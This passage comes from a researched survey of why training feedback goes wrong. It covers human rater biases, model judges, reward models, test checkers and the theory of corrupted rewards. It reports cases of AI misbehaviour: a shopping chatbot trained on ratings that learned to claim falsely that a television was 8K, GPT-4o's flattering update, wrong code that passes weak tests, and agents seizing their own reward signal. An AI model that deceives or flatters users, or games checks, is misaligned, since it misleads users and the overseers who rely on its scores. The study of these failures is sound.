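Longer answers also tend to win. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an analysis in which always picking the longer answer matched 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. Guessing would match about half. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons used to train reward models. When only one answer used lists or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

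A longer or better organised answer may also contain more of what people need, so these figures aren't proof that people are swayed by appearances. To separate these explanations, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest similar. In one example, the model added praise for the user's "insightful question" to an answer about exercise. People chose the flattering version only about half the time, and across five features, including length and jargon, they slightly disliked the exaggerated versions on average (a correlation of −0.12). Much of the apparent preference for these features may therefore be a preference for the quality that usually comes with them. People might still reward subtler flattery.

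The effect of a confident tone is harder to isolate. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies expressed confidence and sycophancy as the features most likely to be entangled with length when a team tries to correct for length. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may judge by length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers carefully.

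### Answering a different question

Feedback can also accurately measure something other than the objective. During training, InstructGPT labelers followed instructions to put helpfulness first, which differed from what the company later said it cared about. Timing can have the same effect, because people usually rate an answer before they know its results.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot that knew the details of three products when the customer didn't. They scored the true value of the customer's choice as −1 for a product that failed to meet the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option.

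Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and none of the three available is 8K. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and the true value is 0. If it falsely claims that one of them is 8K, the customer buys it and the true value is −1, but they may rate the chatbot higher because they haven't yet unpacked the television. Training on immediate ratings produced false claims of this kind. Satisfaction rose during training while true value fell below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing.

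A language model played both the customers and the raters in this training, so the result doesn't measure how easily real shoppers are fooled. As a remedy, the team simulated the outcome of the purchase and showed it to the rater before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and true value then rose together, and the team reports that both also improved for real participants in an online study.

OpenAI ran into a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down had weakened the main reward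 signal, which had limited sycophancy.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI asked testers to focus on tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but favourable reactions in user trials persuaded the company to launch it. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a comforting answer may be reporting their reaction accurately.

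It is harder to say what the feedback should measure over longer periods. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that repeated reassurance can weaken a person's ability to reflect or resolve conflicts, but it warns against replacing people's immediate preferences with one fixed idea of their long-term welfare. Designers would have to decide whose welfare counts and over what period, and they can't settle either question by collecting ratings later.

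### How far instructions and expertise help

One objection is that many of these errors come from untrained people following vague instructions, and there is good evidence for part of this. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers with experts on several aspects of empathy. The median agreement was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the crowdworkers gave higher ratings than the experts.

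Instructions can also address raters' mistaken assumptions. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to bring people's judgements closer to the assumptions built into the learning algorithm. A rater might otherwise judge a clip by the rewards in it when the algorithm is designed for judgements of how good each decision was.

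The largest test of expert raters covered here had mixed results. For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from more than 736 clinicians. In about 5,000 of these, the same clinician also scored both answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The team stresses that the preferred answer was no more harmless than the other in 46% of votes, and no more accurate in 39%.

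Most of those votes were ties, though. The preferred answer scored higher on harmlessness in 54% of votes and lower in only 4%, so when the scores differed, clinicians chose the answer they considered safer about 93% of the time. Choosing the clearer of two equally safe answers isn't a mistake, but it means many expert votes contain no information about safety, and a reward model trained on votes alone can't distinguish them from the rest. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did.

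These scores can't reveal dangers that a clinician overlooked, because the same person chose the answer and scored it. A clinician who misses a wrong dose may prefer the answer that contains it and also rate that answer as safe. Expertise makes this less likely when the error is visible in the text, but even an expert can't see what the text leaves out. In the CUDA example, a software engineer and a novice would read the same log, and neither could tell from it alone whether the agent had stopped or had hidden a failure, though the engineer might have better-founded suspicions.

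## Errors of automated sources: model judges, reward models and tests

Model judges, reward models and checkers do most of the scoring in training. They avoid the errors that fatigue and boredom cause in human raters, but each makes errors of its own, many of them systematic.

### Whether a model judge repeats itself

A model judge receives a prompt, one or two answers and usually a list of criteria. It typically writes a short explanation that ends in a score or a choice. Language models normally pick each word partly at random (sampling), so a judge can reach different verdicts on identical inputs.

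Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. One task was MT-Bench, where the judge reads two chatbots' conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Any two of its runs therefore agreed at most 74% of the time on average, about as often as people agreed with themselves in most of the retests described earlier.

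The team tried two remedies on a simpler task, deciding whether a summary contradicts its source. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Switching off sampling makes a judge give the same verdict every time, but it did not improve accuracy, which was 0.2 to 0.7 points below that of an average single run. The paper treats this as a loss, although the drop was no larger than the usual variation between runs.

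Other judges repeat their verdicts more often. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent 972 comparisons twice to seven language models. Five models from 2026 repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on a varied set of user questions and at least 97% on questions with a definite answer. Two models from 2024 did about as well, so the task and settings probably explain more of the difference from *Rating Roulette* than the models' age does.

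A model judge can score consistently and still be inaccurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small judges score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. But their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with each other. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. That leniency would cancel out when comparing answers, but the weak correlations mean that the judges also ranked the answers differently from people. Because the judges were small and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, these results are weak evidence about today's best judges.

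### Order effects

When a judge compares two answers, their order can decide the verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four language models summarised each article to about 10% of its length. Four judges then compared every pair of summaries in both orders and had to name a winner each time.

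Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Choosing at random would reverse 50%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, but its choices depended on position rather than chance. When the article came before the summaries, it picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on only 1%. When the article came last, it favoured the second summary instead. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

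The summaries in each pair were very similar, and Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they find little else to distinguish two answers.

Lukassen and colleagues found much less order bias in recent models. They counted the verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The swap changed at most 6 additional verdicts per 100 for each of the five models from 2026, which include Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 21 and 37 for the two models from 2024. These results are compatible with the summary study, whose judges were all older than 2026 and whose pairs were probably harder to separate. It remains unclear how the 2026 models would behave on nearly equal answers.

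Order bias also persists in typed decision models, a new type of judge. These models return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text, and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 language model. Six of the eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on user questions when the input was unchanged. Yet all eight had an order bias, which a simple retest would not have revealed. In the worst case, swapping the answers changed 24 verdicts per 100.

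### Circular preferences

A judge has a circular preference if it prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A. Order bias alone can produce one. A judge that always chooses the first answer will do this if it sees A then B, B then C, and C then A. No set of rewards can reproduce these choices, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The Bradley-Terry model would fit equal rewards to all three answers.

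Zarei and colleagues looked for circles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) that order bias could not explain. Each article had four possible sets of three summaries, for 800 sets in all. They kept a set only if the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs, which left between 117 and 365 sets. At most 1.7% of these contained a circle. Picking winners at random would produce circles in 25% of sets, because two of the eight possible combinations of winners are circular. The verdicts that stay the same in both orders therefore form a nearly coherent ranking. However, the test excludes sets in which any verdict changed with the order, and circles may be more common in those sets.

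### Favour for length, tone and the judge's own answers

Before Zarei and colleagues controlled summary length, the longer summary won 74% of the time, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. After they reduced the difference to about one word, the longer summary won 57% of the time. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, because extra words can add facts.

Lukassen and colleagues used padded answers to separate the effect of length from that of content. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the 2026 models penalized it. All five judges sometimes rejected the better answer when it was padded. Subtracting points for length is a sensible correction for the older judge but could make the newer ones worse.

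Tone had the largest effect on typed decision models. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and tone also biased the 2026 language models. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, so tone alone may not explain the effect.

Judges may also favour answers that they wrote themselves. This is hard to measure, because a judge that gives its own answers the highest scores may simply have written the best ones. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore used human ratings as a measure of quality. They collected 5,364 answers from nine language models, had three people rate each answer, and used the same nine models as judges. They then fitted the model

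judge's score = judge's leniency + slope × human score + bonus for own answers + bonus for related models

along with an adjustment for the aspect of quality under review. In one of their illustrations, the slope is 0.8, the bonus for a judge's own answers is 0.25, and there is no leniency. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.4 and its own 0.65.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus and also favoured answers from models in the same family. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Human ratings are an imperfect measure of quality, so part of the bonus may reflect real strengths in a strong model's answers that the raters missed. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, a later model and the only one that both wrote and judged summaries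 in their study.

### Order-swap checks and tie options

A team can check for order bias by having the judge compare each pair of answers twice, with their positions swapped the second time. If the judge picks the same answer both times, the team keeps the result. Otherwise it can discard the pair, record a tie or average the two results. The check doubles the number of judgments. With typed decision models, averaging the two probabilities removes order bias completely, because each answer appears once in each position. Lukassen and colleagues found that averaging changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points.

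Removing order bias doesn't always make a judge agree more with people. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on eight benchmarks in *Opening LLM Judges*. Averaging each judge's results over both answer orders raised mean agreement with human labels from 57.7% to 62.5%. But on LLMBar, whose adversarial questions make the worse answer look better, it lowered agreement from 48.3% to 45.6%. Order bias had pulled the results towards 50%, and removing it exposed a more consistent preference for the wrong answer. Like majority voting, averaging only helps if the remaining judgement is right more often than not.

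Such a judge may still contain better information than its verdicts reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram used human labels to train a small classifier on the judges' activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The classifier reached 84.6% on the same LLMBar questions. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%, so much of this success could have come from length. After the team removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier still reached 68.6%.

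Another remedy is to let the judge declare a tie. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option on its own, order disagreement increased in six of eight settings, although they had expected the option to help when two summaries were too close to separate. Some judges declared a tie in one order and chose a winner in the other. In one layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%, so merely offering the option had changed how it chose between the summaries.

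Allowing ties worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of the summaries and then compared them on four separate criteria. This combination reduced order disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without ties or written analysis. That was a poor baseline, though, because judging by criteria alone had increased disagreement in seven of eight settings compared with simply asking which summary was better. Compared with asking that simple question, the full method reduced disagreement in seven settings and increased it in the other, GPT-4o-mini with the article first, from 28% to 36%.

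The full method also produced a consistent winner on only 9% to 29% of comparisons, compared with 47% to 76% for the simple forced choice. Most of its other verdicts were consistent ties. These ties may be correct, but the study had no human judgements to check them against. A reward model trained mostly on ties also learns little about which features make an answer better.

### Training judges to be consistent

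A judge may give answer A a higher score than answer B but choose B in a direct comparison, like the people who chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to avoid this. It first learned to imitate judgements based on written criteria, then to prefer judgements that ignored order, length and formatting. In the last stage, it received a reward when its scores and comparisons agreed.

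After training, the judge's scores and comparisons agreed in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6% for the original model, so about a third still conflicted. Agreement with human labels on another test rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, or to 74.5% without the final stage. This suggests that training for consistency brought the judge somewhat closer to people, but less than the earlier stages did. The consistency test came from the same data pipeline as the training examples, so the gain in consistency may be smaller on unfamiliar material.

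### Reward models

A reward model receives a prompt and one answer, and returns a number. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its text output with a single score. It normally gives the same input the same score. It scores each answer separately, so it has no order bias. Its rankings can't be circular, because they follow the order of the scores. Its errors are therefore almost entirely systematic.

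Some of these errors come from faulty labels, as in the earlier example of raters under strain. Others arise because the labels don't record why raters preferred an answer. If the preferred answers in a dataset are usually both clearer and longer, a reward model may learn to reward length, even if every rater cared only about clarity.

A reward model also makes new errors when it scores answers unlike those it was trained on. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that this is unavoidable because the number of possible answers multiplies with every token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens, and a training set can contain only a tiny share of them. As training changes the policy, its answers also move further from that set, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Even a small rewording creates a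 sequence that was probably not in the reward model's training data, which may be why its scores can change when the meaning doesn't.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured judges' general accuracy and their sensitivity to irrelevant features. They started with pairs of answers that people had compared. For most features, such as length, formatting or an assertive tone, a language model rewrote the worse answer to include the feature and removed it from the better one. For gender and race, they added a statement such as "I am a woman" to the better answer. Another language model then checked that the better answer was still better.

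Seven reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the human label on 79% to 83% of the original pairs. Perfect agreement may be neither possible nor desirable, since people often disagree about such pairs. The added features reversed between 11% and 27% of the verdicts that had been correct. Two of the models show why accuracy alone is a poor guide:

| | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 |
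|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original pairs | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| Correct verdicts reversed | 11.4% | 23.3% |
| Changes from right to wrong | 288 | 588 |
| Changes from wrong to right | 243 | 161 |

The Skywork model's changes went almost equally in both directions, so they look more like a general sensitivity to rewording than a preference for the added features. They lowered its overall accuracy by 1.5 points. The other model's changes went mostly in one direction, and its accuracy fell by 14 points.

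Zhou and colleagues then trained reward models on extra examples in which a bad answer had one of these features. For a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct verdicts that were reversed fell from 33.3% to 12.2%. Accuracy on the original pairs dropped from 77.0% to 75.5%, and accuracy on JudgeBench, a separate test of judges, fell from 60.9% to 58.3%. A model judge trained with similar examples also reversed fewer correct verdicts but lost 3.7 points on JudgeBench.

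However, the reward model may not have learned to ignore the features. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 80.5% when the team added them, although a model that ignored them should have scored about the same. Since the features usually appeared in the worse answer, both in training and in the test, the model may have learned to treat them as signs of a bad answer. It could then penalise good answers for being long or well formatted.

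### How checkers fail

A checker either compares an output with a stored answer or runs it against unit tests (small programs that run the code and check its results). A false positive is a wrong output that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. Their rates have different denominators:

false positive rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

false negative rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

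The effect of these rates depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose a checker has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%, and an agent produces 1,000 outputs. If 200 are right, the checker accepts 180 right outputs and 40 wrong ones, so 18% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If the task is harder and only 20 are right, the same checker accepts 18 right outputs and 49 wrong ones, so 73% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

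A test suite passes wrong code when it leaves out the cases where the code fails. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list. A faulty version starts from 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. This works for any list that contains a positive number, but it returns 0 for a list containing only −5 and −2. If every test uses positive numbers, the faulty version passes.

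Tests reject correct code when they require something the task didn't ask for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents this in a benchmark of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. A model sees the problem description and the code but not the tests, which check that the problem is fixed and that everything else still works. The tests came from the projects' own fixes, so they can depend on choices that only the original programmer made.

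OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** required a particular implementation. In one problem from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A correct solution that uses another name fails immediately.
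- **Wide tests (18.8%)** checked for extra functions. One fix to the mathematics library SymPy had solved three problems at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- **Other flaws (5.1%)** did not fit either group.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI selected, and the audit didn't look for flaws in the other 362. That 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. These flaws remained even though three experts had reviewed each of the 500 problems in 2024 to remove such flaws.

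Some models pass flawed tests because they have seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. The tests therefore rewarded memory as well as programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

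### Error rates of checkers used in training

The same types of checker supply rewards during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checkers' errors and finds that the direction of the errors depends largely on what a checker tests and who wrote it.

Answer matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. A simple matcher may treat "0.5" as wrong because the stored answer is "1/2". In one study, rule-based matchers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics on average, and 42% to 65% in general science. Almost all the answers they accepted in mathematics were correct. In another study, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

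Many of these errors have trivial causes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested matchers on rewritten answers that were certain to be equivalent to the original, so every rejection was a mistake. It traces most of the failures to details such as a full stop or a new line at the end. Results also depend on the matcher's settings. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent answers. One configuration also consistently accepted wrong answers that were off by one when the stored answer was 10,000 or more.

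Test suites more often accept wrong code. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, passed 15.3% of samples that a larger set of tests rejected. But when researchers inspected such cases, only about half of the programs were wrong, so the larger test set also had errors. On SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker with repeated attempts found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled problems. That figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary agent's accepted fix is wrong.

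Some teams use a model as a checker because it can recognise answers in unfamiliar formats. The results vary widely:

| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% |

MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems. The AceMath figures come from different data, which included deliberately corrupted answers, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the other two rows.

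Nearly all these rates come from fixed collections of outputs, but an agent's outputs change as it learns. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model checked answers without access to a stored solution. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, whose mistakes were presumably harder to spot. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of questions, compared with 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. A checker that performs well at the start of training may therefore perform much worse by the end.

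Formal proof checkers avoid many of these problems. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows. But it can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 flaws, 398 of them confirmed by formal proof. The flaws included statements that were true for trivial reasons, which an agent could prove without solving the intended problem, and statements that couldn't be proved.

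## What cannot be learned from feedback of unknown reliability

People, model judges, reward models and checkers all make systematic errors. Two theorems show that a learner can't detect and correct for these errors from the feedback alone. It also needs a reference it can trust, or a correct assumption about how its source errs.

### Rewards that may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extended the Markov decision process to include false rewards. In their corrupt-reward decision process, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. Each state also has a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

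observed reward = corruption function (true reward)

The corruption function leaves the reward unchanged in states where feedback is accurate. In one of the team's examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. The function turns every true reward there into 1, so the robot observes a perfect score for standing in the shower, however useless that is. The same model covers a checker with a bug, a deceived rater and an agent that takes control of its own reward signal. The error is systematic because the corruption is the same on every visit to a state.

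The team measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best policy would. Worst-case regret is the agent's largest possible regret across the worlds it might be in.

### The mirror world

Suppose any true rewards and any corruption functions are possible. Every world then has a mirror world in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r. The mirror world's corruption functions compensate, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds.

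For example, a robot has 100 steps and can spend each one baking cakes or standing in the shower. It observes a reward of 1 for both.

| | Observed reward in both worlds | True reward in the original world | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking cakes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot has the same information in both worlds, so it follows the same policy. If it bakes for 70 steps, it earns 70 points in the original world and 30 in the mirror world. The best policy earns 100 in either, so the robot's regret is 30 in the original world and 70 in the mirror world. The two regrets add up to 100 however many steps it bakes, so the larger is always at least 50.

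The general proof works the same way. For any policy, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of steps. The policy's two regrets therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, and the larger regret is at least half of that gap. If we choose the pair of worlds with the widest gap, no agent can reduce its worst-case regret below half the maximum. In the example, a robot that ignores its rewards and flips a coin at every step reaches this bound, so the feedback does not improve the worst case.

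More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for an archive of observations of any length. If two worlds produce the same archive but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the archive will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them. The paper notes that a reliable statement of what someone prefers, an intervention, or a justified restriction on the possible worlds could settle which action is right.

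A single trusted measurement showing that cakes are worth 1 would rule out the mirror world. But the robot still wouldn't know whether the shower is worth 0 or 1, because it could also be in a world where both observed rewards are accurate.

### Why it isn't enough to expect corruption

An agent might do better if it knew that corruption was rare. Everitt and colleagues therefore limited the number of corrupt states and made the environment easy. The agent can reach every state and stay there, and many states have a high true reward. They then studied two Bayesian agents, which assign a probability to each possible world and update it as they observe rewards. One tries to maximise the observed reward, while the other treats it only as evidence about the true reward, which it tries to maximise.

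Both agents can still do almost as badly as possible. Suppose there are ten rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two rooms are corrupt. The agent that aims for true reward might distrust the perfect score and settle in the room that shows 0.9. But it would have observed the same rewards in a world where this room is really worth 0.1 and the room that shows 0.1 is really worth 1. Only two rooms are corrupt in that world, and the agent gets 0.9 less than the best room offers at every step. With n rooms, the loss per step is 1 − 1/n.

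This is a worst case, and the agent may be right to consider such a world unlikely. The agent that maximises expected true reward does as well as any agent could, averaged over its own beliefs. Its actual performance depends on whether its initial beliefs about corruption were accurate, and visiting the rooms again can't correct them. Quantilisation, in which an agent chooses at random among high-scoring states, has a lower worst-case regret under the same conditions.

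### Judging a state from somewhere else

These agents can observe a state's reward only while they are in that state, so the robot can never observe the shower's reward from a place where its sensor works. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" when the agent can also learn about a state from other states. For instance, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. In this version of the model, feedback about any state can be false if the agent receives it in a corrupt state, but is always true if the agent receives it elsewhere.

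The paper illustrates the difference with two states, each worth 0 or 1, of which at most one is corrupt:

| Feedback | Readings from state 1 | Readings from state 2 | Possible true rewards (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

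With ordinary feedback, at most one of the two readings could be false, which rules out only (1, 0). With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that both states are corrupt.

The ambiguity is harmless in this example because state 2 is at least as good as state 1 in all three remaining cases. It becomes harmful if a third state also shows a reward of 1. The agent might then settle in state 2 when only state 3 is really worth 1, and ordinary feedback would never reveal the mistake.

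In general, an agent that can reach every state can learn all the true rewards if at least one of these conditions holds for each state:

- The agent can judge it from a state that is known to be free of corruption.
- The agent can judge it from more than 2q states, when at most q states are corrupt.

If at most two states are corrupt, five vantage points are enough to identify the true reward, because at least three show it correctly and form a majority. With four, there could be a tie. Once the agent knows the true rewards, it can learn a good policy, and its average regret per step falls towards zero.

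Condorcet's jury theorem requires independent errors and gives only a probability that the majority is right. The 2q condition guarantees a correct majority, even if all the corrupt states give the same wrong answer. But it requires a limit on the number of corrupt states, which the agent can't work out from the feedback. The proof also gives only a weak upper limit on the expected learning time, about 21 billion steps for a world with ten states, four actions and journeys that take up to five steps on average. It assumes that the agent moves at random, so one that explores better could learn much faster.

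Everitt and colleagues used these conditions to compare several kinds of feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides only one vantage point per state, so it meets neither condition unless there is no corruption. Watching a person act mostly tells the agent about states a few steps away. Stories about how people behave can describe any state from almost anywhere, and people can carefully evaluate the agent's behaviour in a laboratory that the designers have checked. The team considers these last two kinds of feedback the safest.

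That ranking applies to sensor faults, which depend on where the agent is. An evaluator who misunderstands a task will misjudge it wherever the agent is, and the team suggests analysing such errors under different assumptions. A second camera angle, unlike a second evaluator, would count as a new vantage point on the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) uses a similar separation in training, by asking for feedback on an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes.

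Two training methods show what can happen when the majority is wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) trained a model on the majority vote among its own answers. Performance improved at first and then collapsed, while the majority votes became less and less accurate. Training remained stable when the wrong votes were left out, but identifying them required the true answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns whether to trust, ignore or reverse each annotator's feedback. If annotators who systematically oppose the intended reward outnumber those who support it, the method can learn the reverse of that reward.

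### Inferring what a person wants from what they do

A learner could also infer what people want from their behaviour, which is known as inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that this runs into a similar problem. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour.

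Even a learner that knows what the person would do in every situation can't determine the reward function, because for any reward there is some planner that would turn it into the same behaviour. Choosing between two outputs is also behaviour, so this applies to preference comparisons too. Suppose a rater always picks the more accurate of two answers. All of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
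|---|---|---|
| Natural | Accurate answers | Picks the answer they want |
| Reversed | Inaccurate answers | Picks the opposite of what they want |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule that selects accurate answers |
| Greedy | To make exactly the choices they make | Picks whatever satisfies this want most |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid making exactly those choices | Picks whatever satisfies this want least |

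Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three "degenerate". The five explanations predict the same choice every time, so more comparisons can't distinguish them. A learner that adopted the reversed explanation would train an agent to give false answers. By the same argument as for corrupt rewards, the learner's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle the question

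The degenerate explanations look contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then argue as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits can generate the person's behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward produces it. A program for the behaviour therefore needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the simplest explanation.
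2. A degenerate explanation needs only the program for the behaviour and a short addition, such as "want nothing and do this".
3. Each degenerate explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one.

The reversed explanation is also about as short as the natural one, since it only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner.

They argue that the natural explanation is probably much longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods such as chocolate and wine. A full explanation would have to separate this bias from how much each person really values chocolate, and the behaviour alone doesn't provide that information.

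This part of the argument is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. Even small differences in length can matter, because the standard formula for favouring simple explanations halves an explanation's probability with each extra bit, making one that is ten bits longer 1,024 times less likely. If the natural explanation were the shortest, a learner might strongly prefer it to the reversed one. A preference for simplicity might therefore work, but the proof rules out any guarantee that it will.

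People nevertheless tend to agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation. It may also help to look at how someone reaches a decision. In one of their examples, Alice has an excellent poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because his confidence suggests an even better hand. If Alice were a computer program, someone could learn her motive from the code, but only if they knew what its variables stood for.

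### Which assumptions are credible

Both theorems allow for sources that designers would never use, such as a rater who reverses every judgement. Assuming that the source is right more often than wrong on every kind of question is enough to rule out the mirror world. This assumption is often plausible, but it can fail on some kinds of questions. On the adversarial questions in LLMBar, for example, the 50 model judges described earlier agreed with the human labels less than half the time.

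Designers can't test this assumption by measuring how often raters agree, because raters would agree equally often in the mirror world. Agreement statistics can help reveal noise, but a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that most major RLHF papers leave them out of their methods sections.

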